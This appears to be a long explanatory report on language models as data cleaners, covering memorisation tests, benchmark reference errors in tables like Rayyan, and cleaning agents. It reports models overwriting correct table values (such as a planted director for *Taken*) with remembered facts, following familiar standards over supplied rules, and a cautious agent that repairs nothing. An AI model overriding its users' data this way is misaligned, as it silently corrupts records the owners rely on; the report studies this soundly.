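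The film table, Movies, combines records from two websites, IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes. In 190 of its rows, the damaged copy has values from Rotten Tomatoes where the reference has those from IMDb. Many of these values are legitimate, but they count as errors because they differ from the reference. The prompt did not include the preference for IMDb.

For the film *American Ultra*, the damaged copy has "american_ultra", part of its Rotten Tomatoes web address, in place of its IMDb number, tt3316948. The number can't be worked out from the rest of the row. DeepSeek still gave the correct number for 78 of the 190 films, which it can only have known from training. Under invented titles it gave none correctly, and it could not have done so except by luck, because the numbers in the reference were random. The fall from 78 to 0 therefore measures the model's reliance on memory, not its ability to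 reason about unfamiliar films.

In the same 190 rows, the year column holds a range of three years, such as "2014 2015 2016", and the reference has a single year. The cell is identical in the original and both invented versions, so renaming the films left the same three years to choose from. DeepSeek chose the correct year in 173 rows with the real titles, but in only 35 with word titles and 25 with syllable titles.

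The middle year is correct in 167 rows, so a program that always chose it would score 88%. Choosing at random would be right in at least 167 / 3 ≈ 56 rows, or 29%. DeepSeek did worse than that on the invented titles because it mostly chose the first year. The other three commercial models had similar results, with 171 to 176 correct years on real films and 24 to 48 on invented ones. The models probably remembered when the real films came out, and chose arbitrarily when they had no such memory.

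The choice of year was arbitrary because the prompt never specified which one to take. The first year is as reasonable as the middle one to someone who knows neither the film nor the convention. In the terms used for the seed table, the film number is underdetermined and the year is constrained. DeepSeek never received a rule about ranges, so the result does not show that it cannot follow one. A single line in the specification stating the rule would have been enough to reach 88% without any knowledge of films.

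Other columns mix the two problems. The table shows how many errors DeepSeek repaired in five of them.

| Column | Errors | Original | Words | Syllables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film number | 190 | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Year | 190 | 173 | 35 | 25 |
| Duration | 187 | 90 | 42 | 41 |
| Genre | 180 | 44 | 3 | 1 |
| Number of ratings | 768 | 2 | 24 | 90 |

For 105 of the durations, the damaged copy gives hours and minutes where the reference gives minutes. Simple conversion produces the reference value in only 50 cases, because the reference lists a different running time for the rest. DeepSeek made 41 or 42 repairs under invented titles, close to the 50 that conversion alone could achieve. The extra repairs on real films probably came from remembered running times.

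For the number of ratings, a model can't infer the convention from the damaged copy, and memory doesn't help. The damaged copy has a comma in every number of 1,000 or more, and the reference has none. A model that sees commas in all the large numbers has little reason to think they are wrong. DeepSeek removed very few, and all 90 of its repairs under syllable titles came from seven of the 50 prompts. These commas make up 39% of the errors in the original table, so a model's overall score depends heavily on whether it guesses this one rule.

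### A formatting problem with the answer in the cell

Yang and colleagues included a third table, Beers, as a contrast. Its errors can be corrected without outside facts. In 127 rows, the city and state are stuck together, as in "San Francisco CA", and the state column is empty. The other errors are percentage signs after the alcohol content.

Renaming made little difference here for seven of the eight models. GPT-6.1-Sol repaired all 127 cities in the original and in both invented versions. The exception, Qwen3.8-Max, repaired 122 with real names, 108 with word names and 82 with syllable names. It may have relied on recognising the cities to find where the name ended.

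DeepSeek did badly whatever the names, repairing 20 cities in the original and 22 under syllable names. It could split a city from a state, because it repaired all of them once it had seen examples. Without examples, it had no indication that the two belonged in separate columns.

### Examples, repeated records and programs

In a second setting, Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek the damaged and clean versions of 20 rows and told it which cells were wrong. They also tested two methods that do not ask a model to write each value.

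One is Baran, a cleaning program from 2020. As Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) explain in *Collaborative Large and Small Language Models for Accurate and Scalable Data Repair*, Baran uses a cell's surroundings to propose candidate repairs, then chooses among them with small classifiers trained on a few corrections from the user. The other is TabClean, which uses language models to write a cleaning program, then runs that program on the whole data table without the models. The table gives repair F1 in the identity columns, first for the original names and then for the syllable names.

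| Method | Hospital | Movies | Beers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 20 rows at a time | 0.88 → 0.16 | 0.36 → 0.01 | 0.27 → 0.28 |
| DeepSeek, with examples and error positions | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.64 → 0.07 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Baran, with the same information | 0.29 → 0.28 | 0 → 0 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| Baran, whole table and error positions | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| TabClean, whole table | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0 → 0 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

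The examples can reveal the convention, which was all DeepSeek needed on Beers, and they can also contain the missing value itself. The hospital table describes only 45 hospitals in 1,000 rows, so a clean example may include the phone number that is damaged in another row. In Movies, every row is a different film, and the examples barely helped with invented titles. They helped a good deal with real titles, probably because they showed DeepSeek which website's values to recall.

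The error positions probably mattered less. Under word names, DeepSeek had already found about 198 of the 219 damaged hospital cells without being given the positions, yet its F1 still rose from 0.50 to 0.76. A different task gave a similar result. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked three models 154 questions about tables with errors. Marking the relevant errors changed accuracy little. When the models could run code, they scored 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher on tables that people had repaired than on the marked ones. The people repairing the tables had also removed the rows they could not fix, so the models did not have to decide how to handle them.

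Baran repaired few hospital cells when given 20 rows at a time, but it scored above 0.9 under any names when given the whole table. It did better with the whole table because each hospital appears in about 22 rows, and a program can replace a damaged phone number with the intact one from another row. Yang and colleagues had switched off the part of Baran that learns from Wikipedia, so it had no outside information about hospitals, and changing their names did not lower its score. They did not test DeepSeek editing the whole table directly, so DeepSeek's low score under syllable names applies to records that appear only once in the prompt.

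TabClean used DeepSeek too, but to write the program instead of the values. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TabClean*, describe how the system restricts what that program may do. Before it proposes a repair, it has to classify the evidence:

- A fixed conversion produces the value, as when "7.0" becomes "7".
- Other rows or columns supply it, as when nearly all rows for one hospital agree.
- The value depends on knowledge from outside the table.

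The system writes code only for repairs with evidence of the first two kinds. It skips repairs that need outside knowledge or marks them for later checking. Each piece of code has a guard, a condition that must hold before the code changes a cell. The guard on the "7.0" rule, for example, prevents it from changing "1.9519792". The system tests each program on rows that a person has labelled and keeps the best one.

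These restrictions explain TabClean's near-zero scores on Movies, where the film numbers and omitted names are not in the table. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.91 on Movies, but they scored every column of a larger version of the table. A program can score well on that version by repairing formats, without recovering any film numbers.

They also report a precision of 0.99 on Movies and 1.00 on their other five tables, but these figures don't show how often the programs wrote a wrong value. Their scoring counts a false edit only when a program changes a correct cell. If a program replaces one wrong value with another, the cell counts as a missed error and precision stays the same. For example, changing "Germny" to "Germany" in the seed table would not reduce precision.

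TabClean's near-perfect hospital scores may not be typical either. In tests by Wang and colleagues, its F1 over all the hospital columns was 0.87 with 150 labelled rows and 0.13 with ten. With Claude Opus 4.8 in every role, it was 0.62. Labelling the rows takes a person one to two hours per table, which is easier to justify for a table that arrives every month than for one cleaned only once.

### Whether the models had memorized the tables

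A model could know a lot about American hospitals without having seen this table, so Yang and colleagues tested whether models remembered the tables themselves. They showed models the column names and ten consecutive rows and asked for the next row. Much of a row is predictable from the ones before it, so they counted only values that could not be inferred from the ten rows or from simple patterns in the table. On the hospital table, DeepSeek correctly predicted 47% of the values absent from the ten rows, but only 2% after the researchers also excluded values that followed simple patterns.

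The highest accuracy for any model on any table was 8.5%, and the researchers found no positive evidence of memorized rows. On Beers, many replies named real beers from the right brewery but not the next beer in the file, as one would expect if the model had learned about the brewery but had not memorized the table. The commercial models also scored lower on the original tables than on the fresh ones, by 0.03 to 0.07 for hospitals and 0.09 to 0.25 for films, although memorized rows should have raised their scores on the originals.

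The test covered only one of the four commercial models, DeepSeek, and asking for whole rows can miss weaker traces of a table. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) tried several methods on Adult, a widely used public dataset. They asked six models to complete its rows, and none reproduced any row in 250 attempts. But five of the same models did better than chance on multiple-choice questions about the table's contents. Silvestri and colleagues caution that a poor result even on their more sensitive questions does not prove that a model has never seen a table.

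## Correct table values replaced by familiar facts

A model that remembers facts about real films can sometimes correct errors in a film table even when nothing in the table indicates the right value. This memory is harmful when the model uses it to overwrite a value that should stay. Yang and colleagues tested this by listing the wrong directors for well-known films and treating those entries as the correct table values. Four commercial models replaced them with the real directors in 68% to 100% of cases. When prompted to favour the table over outside knowledge, the models made this change in 0% to 40% of cases.

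Only the second result is clearly a failure. The right answer to the first prompt depends on which source takes priority, and the prompt didn't specify that.

### Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken*

Yang and colleagues reassigned the directors of 57 films in both the damaged table and the reference copy. They also changed the director's name wherever else it occurred, so that no other column could supply the real one. For example, Pierre Morel directed the 2008 film *Taken*, but both tables name Stanley Kubrick, so a model cleaning the table is correct only if it keeps Kubrick.

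Each film appeared under its real title, under a title with one vowel changed ("Takun") and under an invented title, while the rest of the row stayed the same. The researchers separately asked each model who had directed the real films, and scored it only on the films whose directors it named correctly.

The standard prompt was an instruction to clean the table and preserve correct cells. The table-first prompt also included an instruction to give evidence in the table more weight than real-world knowledge. In the table below, the first two columns of figures show the number of films whose real director the model restored. The last two show the number of invented titles for which the model changed the director at all.

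| | Real title, standard | Real title, table-first | Invented title, standard | Invented title, table-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 of 57 | 12 of 57 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 of 57 | 23 of 57 | 14 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 of 57 | 10 of 57 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 53 of 57 | 0 of 57 | 7 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 56 | 15 of 56 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 of 52 | 5 of 52 | 0 | 0 |
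| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 of 55 | 35 of 55 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37 of 53 | 32 of 53 | 0 | 0 |

The results with invented titles show that the models made most of the edits because they recognised the film. They still changed some directors under invented titles, perhaps because a few rows look odd under any title. For example, one row lists Kubrick, who died in 1999, as the director of a 2008 film. But none of those edits inserted the real film's director.

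The table-first instruction helped the commercial models far more than the downloadable ones. Together, the four commercial models restored 205 of 228 directors under the standard prompt and 45 under the table-first prompt. For the four downloadable models, the count fell only from 100 to 87 of 216.

The two larger Qwen2.5 models restored far more directors than the smallest. Greater knowledge doesn't explain the difference, since the counts include only films whose director the model could name. The smallest model may have missed the cells, as it missed or failed to repair most of the damaged hospital names.

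Models replaced cities much less often. Yang and colleagues also assigned 24 hospitals and 48 breweries to other real cities. Under the standard prompt, no model restored the real city for more than 4.2% of the hospitals or 14% of the breweries whose real city it knew. The researchers had made the rest of the location consistent with the new city, so the row supported it. Models may also recall a hospital's city from its name less readily than a film's director from its title.

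### Whether restoring the real director is an error

Many people given the standard prompt would also replace Kubrick with Morel, because the instruction is to correct errors and the table is wrong about the film. In the terms used for the seed table, "Pierre Morel" is true and "Stanley Kubrick" is faithful to the source, and the prompt doesn't give either priority. A model that makes the replacement is therefore not disobeying the prompt, and the rates of 68% to 100% measure how readily the models act on what they know.

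A model should keep a table's value when the table's owner has a reason to differ from public knowledge. Wang and Liu point out that the values may be private, local, hypothetical or more recent than the model's training. Recent values are probably the most dangerous case in ordinary business data. If a hospital has moved since the model was trained, a model that restores the old address undoes a correct update, and the change looks like a sensible correction. Someone who plants errors in a table to test a program also needs the model to leave those errors in place.

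In other cases, models should rely on outside knowledge. DeepSeek correctly recalled 78 IMDb numbers that the damaged film table lacked, and a strict table-first rule would forbid those repairs. In medicine, following the input can be harmful. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave confident answers based on altered medical evidence, even when it was dangerous or implausible. The paper argues that models may put too much weight on faithfulness to the input.

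Users can't rely on a model's default behavior, because models sometimes override the data they are given and sometimes leave errors in it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) describes models that correct a false claim when they see it alone but not when it appears in a routine task whose instructions discourage extra comments. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that models sometimes ignore the information supplied and sometimes follow it too rigidly. Both problems persisted across different prompts and after further training.

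### Corrections in summaries and rewrites

The same conflict arises when a model summarizes or rephrases a document. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harmful factuality hallucination" for output that is true but contradicts its source. If a student's essay calls Confucius an American philosopher and the summary calls him Chinese, a teacher who reads only the summary won't learn of the mistake.

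Li and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names in them using two methods. One method converted a name into an embedding, added random noise, and picked the nearest word in a vocabulary. The other used GPT-4o to generate a similar but wrong name, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. Eight models from OpenAI and Meta then summarised the texts, or rephrased them under an instruction to preserve the meaning. A program counted a case as harmful factuality if the output contained the original name and not the replacement.

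By this count, the models restored between 0.45% and 10.47% of the altered names, depending on the model, the task and the method of alteration. These rates look low partly because the outputs leave out many names. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the percentage of names restored among those that appeared in the output in either original or altered form.

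| Task and method | Restored | Kept as altered | Both versions | Neither | Restored, as share of names mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, noise | 5.35% | 10.66% | 0.65% | 83.34% | 32% |
| Summary, GPT-4o's choice | 2.11% | 18.71% | 0.86% | 78.32% | 10% |
| Rewrite, noise | 10.47% | 41.62% | 1.58% | 46.33% | 20% |
| Rewrite, GPT-4o's choice | 2.28% | 51.80% | 1.90% | 44.02% | 4% |

GPT-4o was more likely to restore the original name when it had been replaced with noise than with a plausible wrong name, possibly because the noise was a single vocabulary word, which often looks out of place where a full name stood.

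Some of the restored names may have come from the article itself, which can mention a name more than once. Li and colleagues checked this with summaries of texts altered by the second method. For names in the first quarter of an article, GPT-4o's restoration rate fell from 4.39% to 1.67% when they excluded names that occur more than once. They conclude that the overall pattern holds, but the lower figure is better evidence of recall.

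Larger models usually restored more names than smaller ones from the same family, although the small reasoning model o4-mini had the highest rate for summaries, 7.65%. Adding the instruction "Only use the context and knowledge in the given text" roughly halved the rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. As with the film directors, telling the models what to prioritize reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

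### Familiar rules in place of the supplied ones

A model can also replace an unfamiliar rule with a familiar one. The PKCS#1 v1.5 standard specifies, byte by byte, how to build a common type of digital signature. Kozyreva and Hoque (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*, wanted malformed signatures to test whether security software would reject them. They wrote the standard as a formal grammar and used a program to make 1,500 altered versions. For each version, they asked GPT-5-nano to write a script that generates messages under the altered rules, and instructed it not to fix the grammar.

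| What the script did | Scripts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the altered grammar | 262 | 17.5% |
| Ignored the change and followed the real standard | 17 | 1.1% |
| Made the change but miscalculated the padding | 402 | 26.8% |
| Made part of the change, where the altered rules contradicted each other | 440 | 29.3% |
| Made part of the change, for no apparent reason | 270 | 18.0% |
| Produced random text | 106 | 7.1% |
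| No working script | 3 | 0.2% |

Kozyreva and Hoque count all 1,238 cases outside the first row as hallucinations, which gives a rate of 82.5%. Only the 17 scripts in the second row clearly replace a correct table value with the familiar standard. Most of the others involve faulty arithmetic or instructions that no script could satisfy.

Scripts followed the real standard more often when the altered grammar closely resembled it. When the program changed only a condition, such as the minimum length of the padding, but not the layout, 8 of 99 scripts (8.1%) followed the real standard, compared with 9 of 1,401 (0.6%) for all other alterations. Kozyreva and Hoque suggest that the resemblance makes it easier for the model to recognise the standard and use it instead.

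Even these small numbers may be slightly too high, because some alterations only deleted a condition, and an ordinary message still satisfies the remaining rules. The prompt also included the line "Prefer valid outputs when possible", which a model could take to mean valid under the real standard. However, 1,497 of the 1,500 scripts ran, giving no sign of a problem. The test covered one small model, so the rates may not apply to other models.

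Company data poses the same problem more often, because companies have their own versions of public tools. The software company SAP gives its customers SIGNAL, a language for querying data about business processes. It resembles SQL, the standard database language, but differs in some rules. *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering* (Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models translated 200 plain-English requests into SIGNAL. With only a short instruction, GPT-4o got 7% right. Three example queries raised this to 27%, but adding the documentation lowered it to 20%. The documentation also lowered the scores of two other models, and only Llama 3.1 improved, from 29% to 35%.

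With the documentation in the prompt, 75 of GPT-4o's queries broke the rules of SIGNAL's syntax:

- 50 grouped or sorted by a column's name, as SQL permits, where SIGNAL requires the column's number.
- 14 used a forbidden character, such as the asterisk that SQL allows when counting rows.
- 11 had the wrong overall structure.

The prompt included explicit rules against such mistakes. Bodensohn and colleagues were surprised by how little effect the rules had, and suggest that SQL's prominence in the training data may be the cause.

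However, SQL habits account for less than half of the failures. GPT-4o got about 160 of the 200 requests wrong, so at least 85 failures had other causes. Models often used column names from the documentation's explanations as if they were part of the request, so a long specification can itself introduce errors. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow the documentation better. The syntax errors were easy to notice because a query that breaks SIGNAL's rules doesn't run, whereas replacing a director's name in a table doesn't trigger an error.

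### When to state the priority and how to test it

Supplying the specification is usually enough when it only determines how a fact is written. In the HuBMAP records, there is no reason for a model that can look up the permitted terms to choose "nanogram" over "ng", since both name the same unit. The instructions must also say that the table and the supplied rules take priority over the model's general knowledge when the table may rightly differ from public facts, or when the rules are similar to a famous standard but not identical to it.

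The priority can differ between columns. For a table that combines two sources, Yang and colleagues recommend naming the preferred one, such as IMDb for film credits. In the seed bank, the packet from Passau that reads "Austria" needs a line like this in the rule sheet:

- Country: the country on the packet, as a two-letter code. If the town lies in another country, keep the code and report the conflict.

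A model that follows this line writes "AT" and flags the row, which lets it use what it knows without overwriting anything. The film test offered no way to flag a row, so a model that noticed Kubrick's name could only replace it or leave it without comment.

Yang and colleagues also recommend that evaluations include cells that must stay unchanged. Some should contradict well-known facts, since a model is most likely to overwrite those cells. Matching rows with invented names can show whether the model is recalling facts or just editing too much.

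Even a perfect score on a small test leaves room for doubt. If a model overwrites each protected value with probability r, and independently of the others, the chance that it overwrites none of n values is:

(1 − r)^n

Setting this to 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n. GPT-6.1-Sol's result of 0 in 57 is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 5%, or 500 wrong edits in a table of 10,000 such films. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 test cells with no overwrites.

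The test cells should also be as hard as the cells in the real cleaning task. Wang and Liu instructed models to use only the football tables in the prompt. When the answer was in a single table, GPT-5.4-Mini was as accurate on altered facts as on real ones. Its accuracy on altered facts was 10 points lower when it had to connect tables, and 19 points lower when it also had to work out which rows mattered, for example by date. In many of the changed answers that the researchers read, the model's explanation relied on real-world knowledge instead of the altered values.

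Where the table must always win, a program can enforce the rule by rejecting every edit the model proposes to the protected columns.

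## A test dataset whose reference values are wrong

All the scores so far depend on the reference values, and some public reference values are wrong. Yang and colleagues found a severe case in Rayyan, a table of 1,000 academic articles that researchers use to test cleaning programs. Many of its reference dates and page numbers are scrambled versions of originally correct values. In one output from the TabClean program, 434 of the 461 edits that counted as repairs (94%) scrambled a date in the same way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got no credit when it restored a journal's correct identifier.

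### Scrambled dates and pages

Like the hospital and film tables, Rayyan comes as a damaged copy and a reference copy. The two differ in 948 of 11,000 cells, for example:

| Field | Damaged copy | Reference copy |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1/1/13 | 1/13/01 |
| Pages | 70-6 | Jun-70 |
| Journal identifier (ISSN) | Mar-22 | 22-Mar |

In all 722 differences in the date column, the damaged copy writes the date as month/day/year and the reference writes it as day/year/month. For example, 4/2/15 (2 April 2015) becomes 2/15/04, which an American reader would take for 15 February 2004, and 1/1/71 becomes 1/71/01, which is not a date in any usual order.

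"70-6" is a common short form for pages 70 to 76. A spreadsheet program that reads it as a year and a month will display "Jun-70". In 31 of the 32 differences in the page column, a page range has become a value with a month name in this way. Yang and colleagues attribute these changes to spreadsheets based on the pattern, not on a record of how the file was made.

A program can earn credit for a repair only in the 948 cells where the copies differ, so errors in less than a tenth of the reference values can determine almost the whole score.

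### Checking the reference against PubMed

To find out which copy was right, Yang and colleagues compared a sample of 279 of these cells with PubMed, a public database of biomedical articles. They searched for each article by title and found a close match for 152 cells, or 54.5%.

| Type of value | Cells that differ | Sampled cells matched to PubMed | Reference value failed | Damaged copy's value passed |
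|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 722 | 44 | 43 | 42 |
| Text with altered characters | 107 | 38 | 38 | not checked |
| Volume or issue | 75 | 46 | 28 | 17 |
| Pages | 32 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| ISSN | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

About 95% of the reference values in these cells fail the check, weighted by how common each type is. For dates and pages, the damaged copy passed it in 59 of 62 cases. A program that correctly leaves those cells unchanged is counted as missing an error in each one.

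The check could not cover nearly half of the sampled cells because they had no match in PubMed, and the articles PubMed lacks may differ from the rest. The dataset does not document what its date column means, so the researchers compared only the year of publication. For volumes and issues, they checked only whether a value should be present. Two reference volumes of "1" therefore passed although PubMed has 31 and 21, so the failure rate for these values is probably too low.

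However, the main conclusion doesn't depend much on the match rate, because "Jun-70" is not a page range regardless of what PubMed contains, and the date rule holds in all 722 cells.

### Credit for reproducing the conversion

For Rayyan, TabClean learned from 150 labelled rows. Labels taken from the reference copy include scrambled dates, so TabClean learns from them to scramble the rest. Its safeguards don't prevent this, because they permit a fixed conversion that the labelled rows support, such as the rule that turns 1/1/13 into 1/13/01.

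Yang and colleagues scored an archived TabClean output on the remaining 850 rows, which contained 808 supposed errors. The program had changed 498 cells, and 461 of the new values matched the reference:

F1 = 2 × 461 / (498 + 808) ≈ 0.71

Precision was 93%. If the 434 date conversions count as damage instead, at most 27 of the 498 edits, or about 5%, were good repairs.

Wang and colleagues, who built TabClean, report a higher F1 of 0.92 on Rayyan, apparently from a different run. That score must also have come largely from scrambled dates. Suppose a program left every date alone and matched the reference in all of the other 226 cells. Its score would be:

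F1 = 2 × 226 / (226 + 948) ≈ 0.39

The older program Baran scored 0.36 in the same comparison, and two other cleaners based on language models, Cocoon and IterClean, scored 0.00. HoloClean also scored 0.00, mainly because the reference value was among its candidates for only 2% of the errors. TabClean cost about twice as much as IterClean to run on Rayyan ($1.66 against $0.85). Wang and colleagues justify the expense by the rise in F1 from 0.00 to 0.92, but most of that rise has no value to anyone who needs the dates.

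A score of 0.00 is just as hard to interpret. Cocoon's project page shows what the program did to the first 100 rows of Rayyan, though perhaps not in the run that Wang and colleagues scored. It rewrote 4/2/15 as 2015-04-02, a clear standard format that gets no credit when the reference is 2/15/04. It also left the author field empty in 87 of the 100 rows, most of which had listed authors before. The score shows neither the useful date change nor the serious damage to the author field.

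### Restoring an ISSN from "Mar-22"

DeepSeek, given no examples, scored an F1 of 0.002 on the Rayyan dataset. One of its edits changed "Mar-22" to the ISSN (an eight-digit journal identifier) 0003-3022, which matches the PubMed record with the same title. The edit counted as wrong because the reference value is "22-Mar".

The cell probably became "Mar-22" when a spreadsheet program interpreted 0003-3022 as March 3022 and displayed only the last two digits of the year. This is an inference from the pattern, but other values in the column fit it. Cocoon's page lists 17 different month-like values in the ISSN column, including "Jan-68" for the journal *Acta Neurochirurgica*, whose ISSN is 0001-6268.

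The same page shows the ISSNs 0007-1420 and 0007-0963 intact, which also fits the explanation. As dates, they would fall in the years 1420 and 963, before Excel's calendar starts in 1900. The reference value "22-Mar" could come from a second conversion, in which a spreadsheet interpreted "Mar-22" as the 22nd of March.

If this is what happened, the cell still fixes six of the eight digits: 0003-??22. The check digit narrows the choice further. To test an ISSN, multiply the first seven digits by 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, add up the results, and add the final digit. The total must be divisible by 11. For the number DeepSeek wrote:

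(0×8) + (0×7) + (0×6) + (3×5) + (3×4) + (0×3) + (2×2) + 2 = 33 = 3 × 11

With unknown digits a and b in the gap, the total is:

15 + 4a + 3b + 4 + 2 = 4a + 3b + 21

There are 81 possible years from 1900 on that end in 22, from 1922 to 9922. Eight of them give a valid total:

| Digits in the gap | 25 | 30 | 46 | 51 | 67 | 72 | 88 | 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 44 | 33 | 55 | 44 | 66 | 55 | 77 | 66 |

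The arithmetic doesn't favour 30 over the other seven. In the terms used for the seed table, the error is constrained, and only knowledge of the journal can identify the right value. DeepSeek probably recalled the number from details elsewhere in the row. A model that picked one of the eight at random would be wrong seven times out of eight, and its answer would always pass the check-digit test. A program could look up the journal in a register instead of guessing. Cocoon left all 17 month-like values blank.

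### Gene names that became dates

Spreadsheets were introducing silent errors like these long before anyone cleaned data with a language model. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) reports that researchers first described the problem in 2004. By default, Excel changes the gene name SEPT2 to "2-Sep" and MARCH1 to "1-Mar". It also changes the laboratory identifier 2310009E13 to 2.31E+13, because the E makes it look like scientific notation. A person can often work out the gene from "2-Sep", but can't recover the identifier's missing digits from the cell.

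*Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) scanned files that accompanied papers from 2014 to 2020. Of 11,117 articles with gene lists in Excel, 3,436 (30.9%) contained gene names that Excel had converted, and the problem did not decline after the 2016 warning. Some names had become five-digit numbers, which is how Excel stores dates.

The databases that researchers use to interpret gene lists don't recognise dates, so a gene whose name has been converted to one can drop out of the analysis. *Gene Updater*, which presents a tool for restoring the names, warns that other scientists may reuse the faulty lists and carry the errors into later papers.

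Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, also used Rayyan, among other datasets, to train a model that adds realistic errors to clean tables. They give its error rate as 8.62%, or 948 of 11,000 cells, the same number that Yang and colleagues audited. They attribute the errors to manual entry and the merging of several sources. If their labels follow the two copies, they trained the model to treat 1/13/01 as a clean date and 1/1/13 as a realistic error.

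### A hospital in the wrong county

A reference value can also be wrong where the two copies agree. In the hospital table, both copies place Helen Keller Memorial Hospital in Jefferson County, Alabama, but its city, Sheffield, is in Colbert County. Because the copies agree, any change to the county counts as a false edit. Three of the four commercial models that Yang and colleagues tested corrected some of these cells, which lowered their precision.

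For a model, the error in the hospital table is much like the listing of Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken*, though the hospital error seems to have been accidental. The invalid values in the HuBMAP reference records also favoured copying a value over correcting it.

### What to inspect before trusting a repair score

Yang and colleagues recommend looking at the edits that a reference rewards and comparing its values with independent records. In Rayyan, even a few quick checks would have exposed the problem:

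- Group the differences between the two copies by column and by rule. A single date rule accounts for 722 of Rayyan's 948 differences.
- Test the reference values against the specification. "22-Mar" is not an ISSN, and 1/71/01 is not a usable date.
- Read some of the credited edits. If someone had picked three of TabClean's 461 at random, the chance of seeing no scrambled date would have been less than 1 in 5,000.
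- Report format conversions separately from changes in content, and recalculate the score without any suspect column.
- State which version of the dataset the score refers to and which rows the program learned from. The copy of Rayyan distributed with TabClean has 960 differences instead of 948.

These checks work well for errors that follow a rule, but they would miss an isolated error, such as one hospital listed in the wrong county. To find that kind of error, an evaluator has to compare a sample of the reference values with an outside source. The sample should include cells where the two copies agree, because the PubMed check of Rayyan did not cover those cells.

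## Agents cleaning data that have no clean copy

The errors in Rayyan were found because PubMed holds many of the same facts. Most private tables have no such counterpart, so a cleaning program has to judge each odd value from the table itself and whatever documentation exists. Fadlallah tested seven versions of a cleaning program under these conditions, in 126 runs on financial, clinical and radiation-monitoring data. A version without a language model was best at detecting planted errors, with an F1 of 0.561, while the best agent reached 0.421. All seven versions were very poor at repair. The most cautious agent made no harmful changes and no repairs.

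### Errors, rare readings and unwritten conventions

On 25 February 2022, readings from radiation monitors around the Chornobyl nuclear plant rose suddenly as Russian military vehicles entered the area. People speculated that the vehicles had stirred up contaminated soil or that the plant was leaking. Wood, Beresford and colleagues (2023), in *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil*, found neither explanation plausible. They suggest that disruption to the monitors' wireless signals may have caused the high readings.

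A program that had only the readings could not have determined whether the spike was a leak or a fault. Smoothing it away might have erased the first sign of a leak, and keeping it without comment might have presented a fault as a real measurement. An odd value can also follow a convention that nobody wrote down, such as entering 999 when a sensor is switched off.

The table shows when Fadlallah's program should take each of its six actions:

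| Action | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe repair | The value is clearly wrong and strong evidence supports the correction | Standardising a date format |
| Conditional repair | The correction depends on a stated assumption | Converting a unit that the data imply but do not name |
| Flag only | The value is suspicious, but the evidence is too weak to change it | A sudden jump in a sensor reading |
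| Preserve | The value is unusual but may be real | A rare clinical result |
| Human review | The case is risky or ambiguous | Two sources that conflict |
| Reject repair | A proposed change lacks support | Replacing a number only because it is extreme |

In the seed table, removing the unit from "9.1 g" would be a safe repair, while "Austr." would go to a person.

### The seven versions

| Version | What it has |
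|---|---|
| A0 | A language model with a description of the columns and up to ten sample rows |
| A1 | No language model, only fixed checks for missing values, duplicates, wrong data types and out-of-range numbers |
| A2 | A language model with a profile, which is a statistical summary of the whole table |
| A3 | A2 plus executable checks (Python code that tests suspected errors) and repair scripts that can be undone |
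| A4 | A3 plus evidence retrieved from a small collection of documents |
| A5 | A4 plus source ranking and citation alignment, a check of whether the cited evidence matches the decision |
| A6 | A5 plus a conservative policy that allows a repair only if the error is clear, evidence supports the rule and the change can be undone |

Fadlallah ran each version three times on the original tables and three times on copies with planted errors:

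7 versions × 3 tables × 2 conditions × 3 repeats = 126 runs

Each damaged copy had 30 to 33 planted errors, such as missing values, impossible numbers and duplicate rows. It also had five unusual but valid values. Accuracy scores exist only for these copies, because nobody knows which odd values in the original tables are wrong.

All the versions with a language model used gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this model can run on a machine with 16 GB of memory, but its small size limits its performance on tasks that depend on knowledge.

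### Finding the planted errors

| Version | Problems listed per run | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0, model with sample rows | 3.2 | 0.074 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| A1, fixed checks | 22.6 | 0.687 | 0.484 | 0.561 |
| A2, model with profile | 9.4 | 0.727 | 0.200 | 0.307 |
| A3, executable checks | 10.1 | 0.884 | 0.267 | 0.402 |
| A4, retrieved evidence | 11.2 | 0.928 | 0.277 | 0.407 |
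| A5, ranked sources | 12.7 | 0.804 | 0.264 | 0.376 |
| A6, conservative policy | 12.8 | 0.885 | 0.302 | 0.421 |

From A2 onwards, most of the problems the agents listed were real, but they listed too few. The average copy had 31 planted errors. If each entry matched one error, A6's 12.8 entries could cover at most 41% of them. The model's answers were limited to 3,000 tokens, which may have kept the lists short.

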